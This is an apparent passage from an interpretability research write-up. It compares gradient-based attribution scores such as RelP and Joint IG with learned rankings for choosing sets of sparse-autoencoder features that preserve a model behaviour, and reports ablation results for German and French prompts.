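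Removing several features together usually lowered the rate of the behaviour more than removing the best one alone. For German in a 1-billion-parameter model, the rate fell by 86 percentage points, compared with 60 for the best single feature. But for French at layer 26 of the larger model, removing the whole set lowered the rate by only 6 points, while removing one feature lowered it by 20. Interactions between the features could explain this, but picking the best of up to ten features on 100 prompts also inflates the single-feature result.

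### Selecting by score or optimising the set

Scores have practical advantages over a learned ranking. One backward pass gives a score for every feature on a single prompt, in the units of the metric. A learned ranking needs a dataset and a training run, which took 5,000 backward passes per task in the SAE comparison. The learned scores also have no units, since adding 100 to all of them wouldn't change any of the weights. Sets chosen by score can also work well. Those that Guo and colleagues selected had large effects on new prompts, and a single backward pass with RelP was enough to find useful sets in Pythia-70M.

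Even an accurate list of single-feature effects leaves out interactions between features, so a researcher who wants the smallest set that preserves a behaviour has good reason to search for that set directly. But training for the largest logit difference produces circuits whose logit difference exceeds the full model's. If the aim is to explain the model's normal behaviour, the objective should penalise overshooting as well as falling short.

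The two approaches can also be combined, using scores to narrow millions of active features to a few thousand and then training to choose among those. Joint IG is safer than the plain gradient for the first step because it keeps pairs of redundant features on the shortlist.
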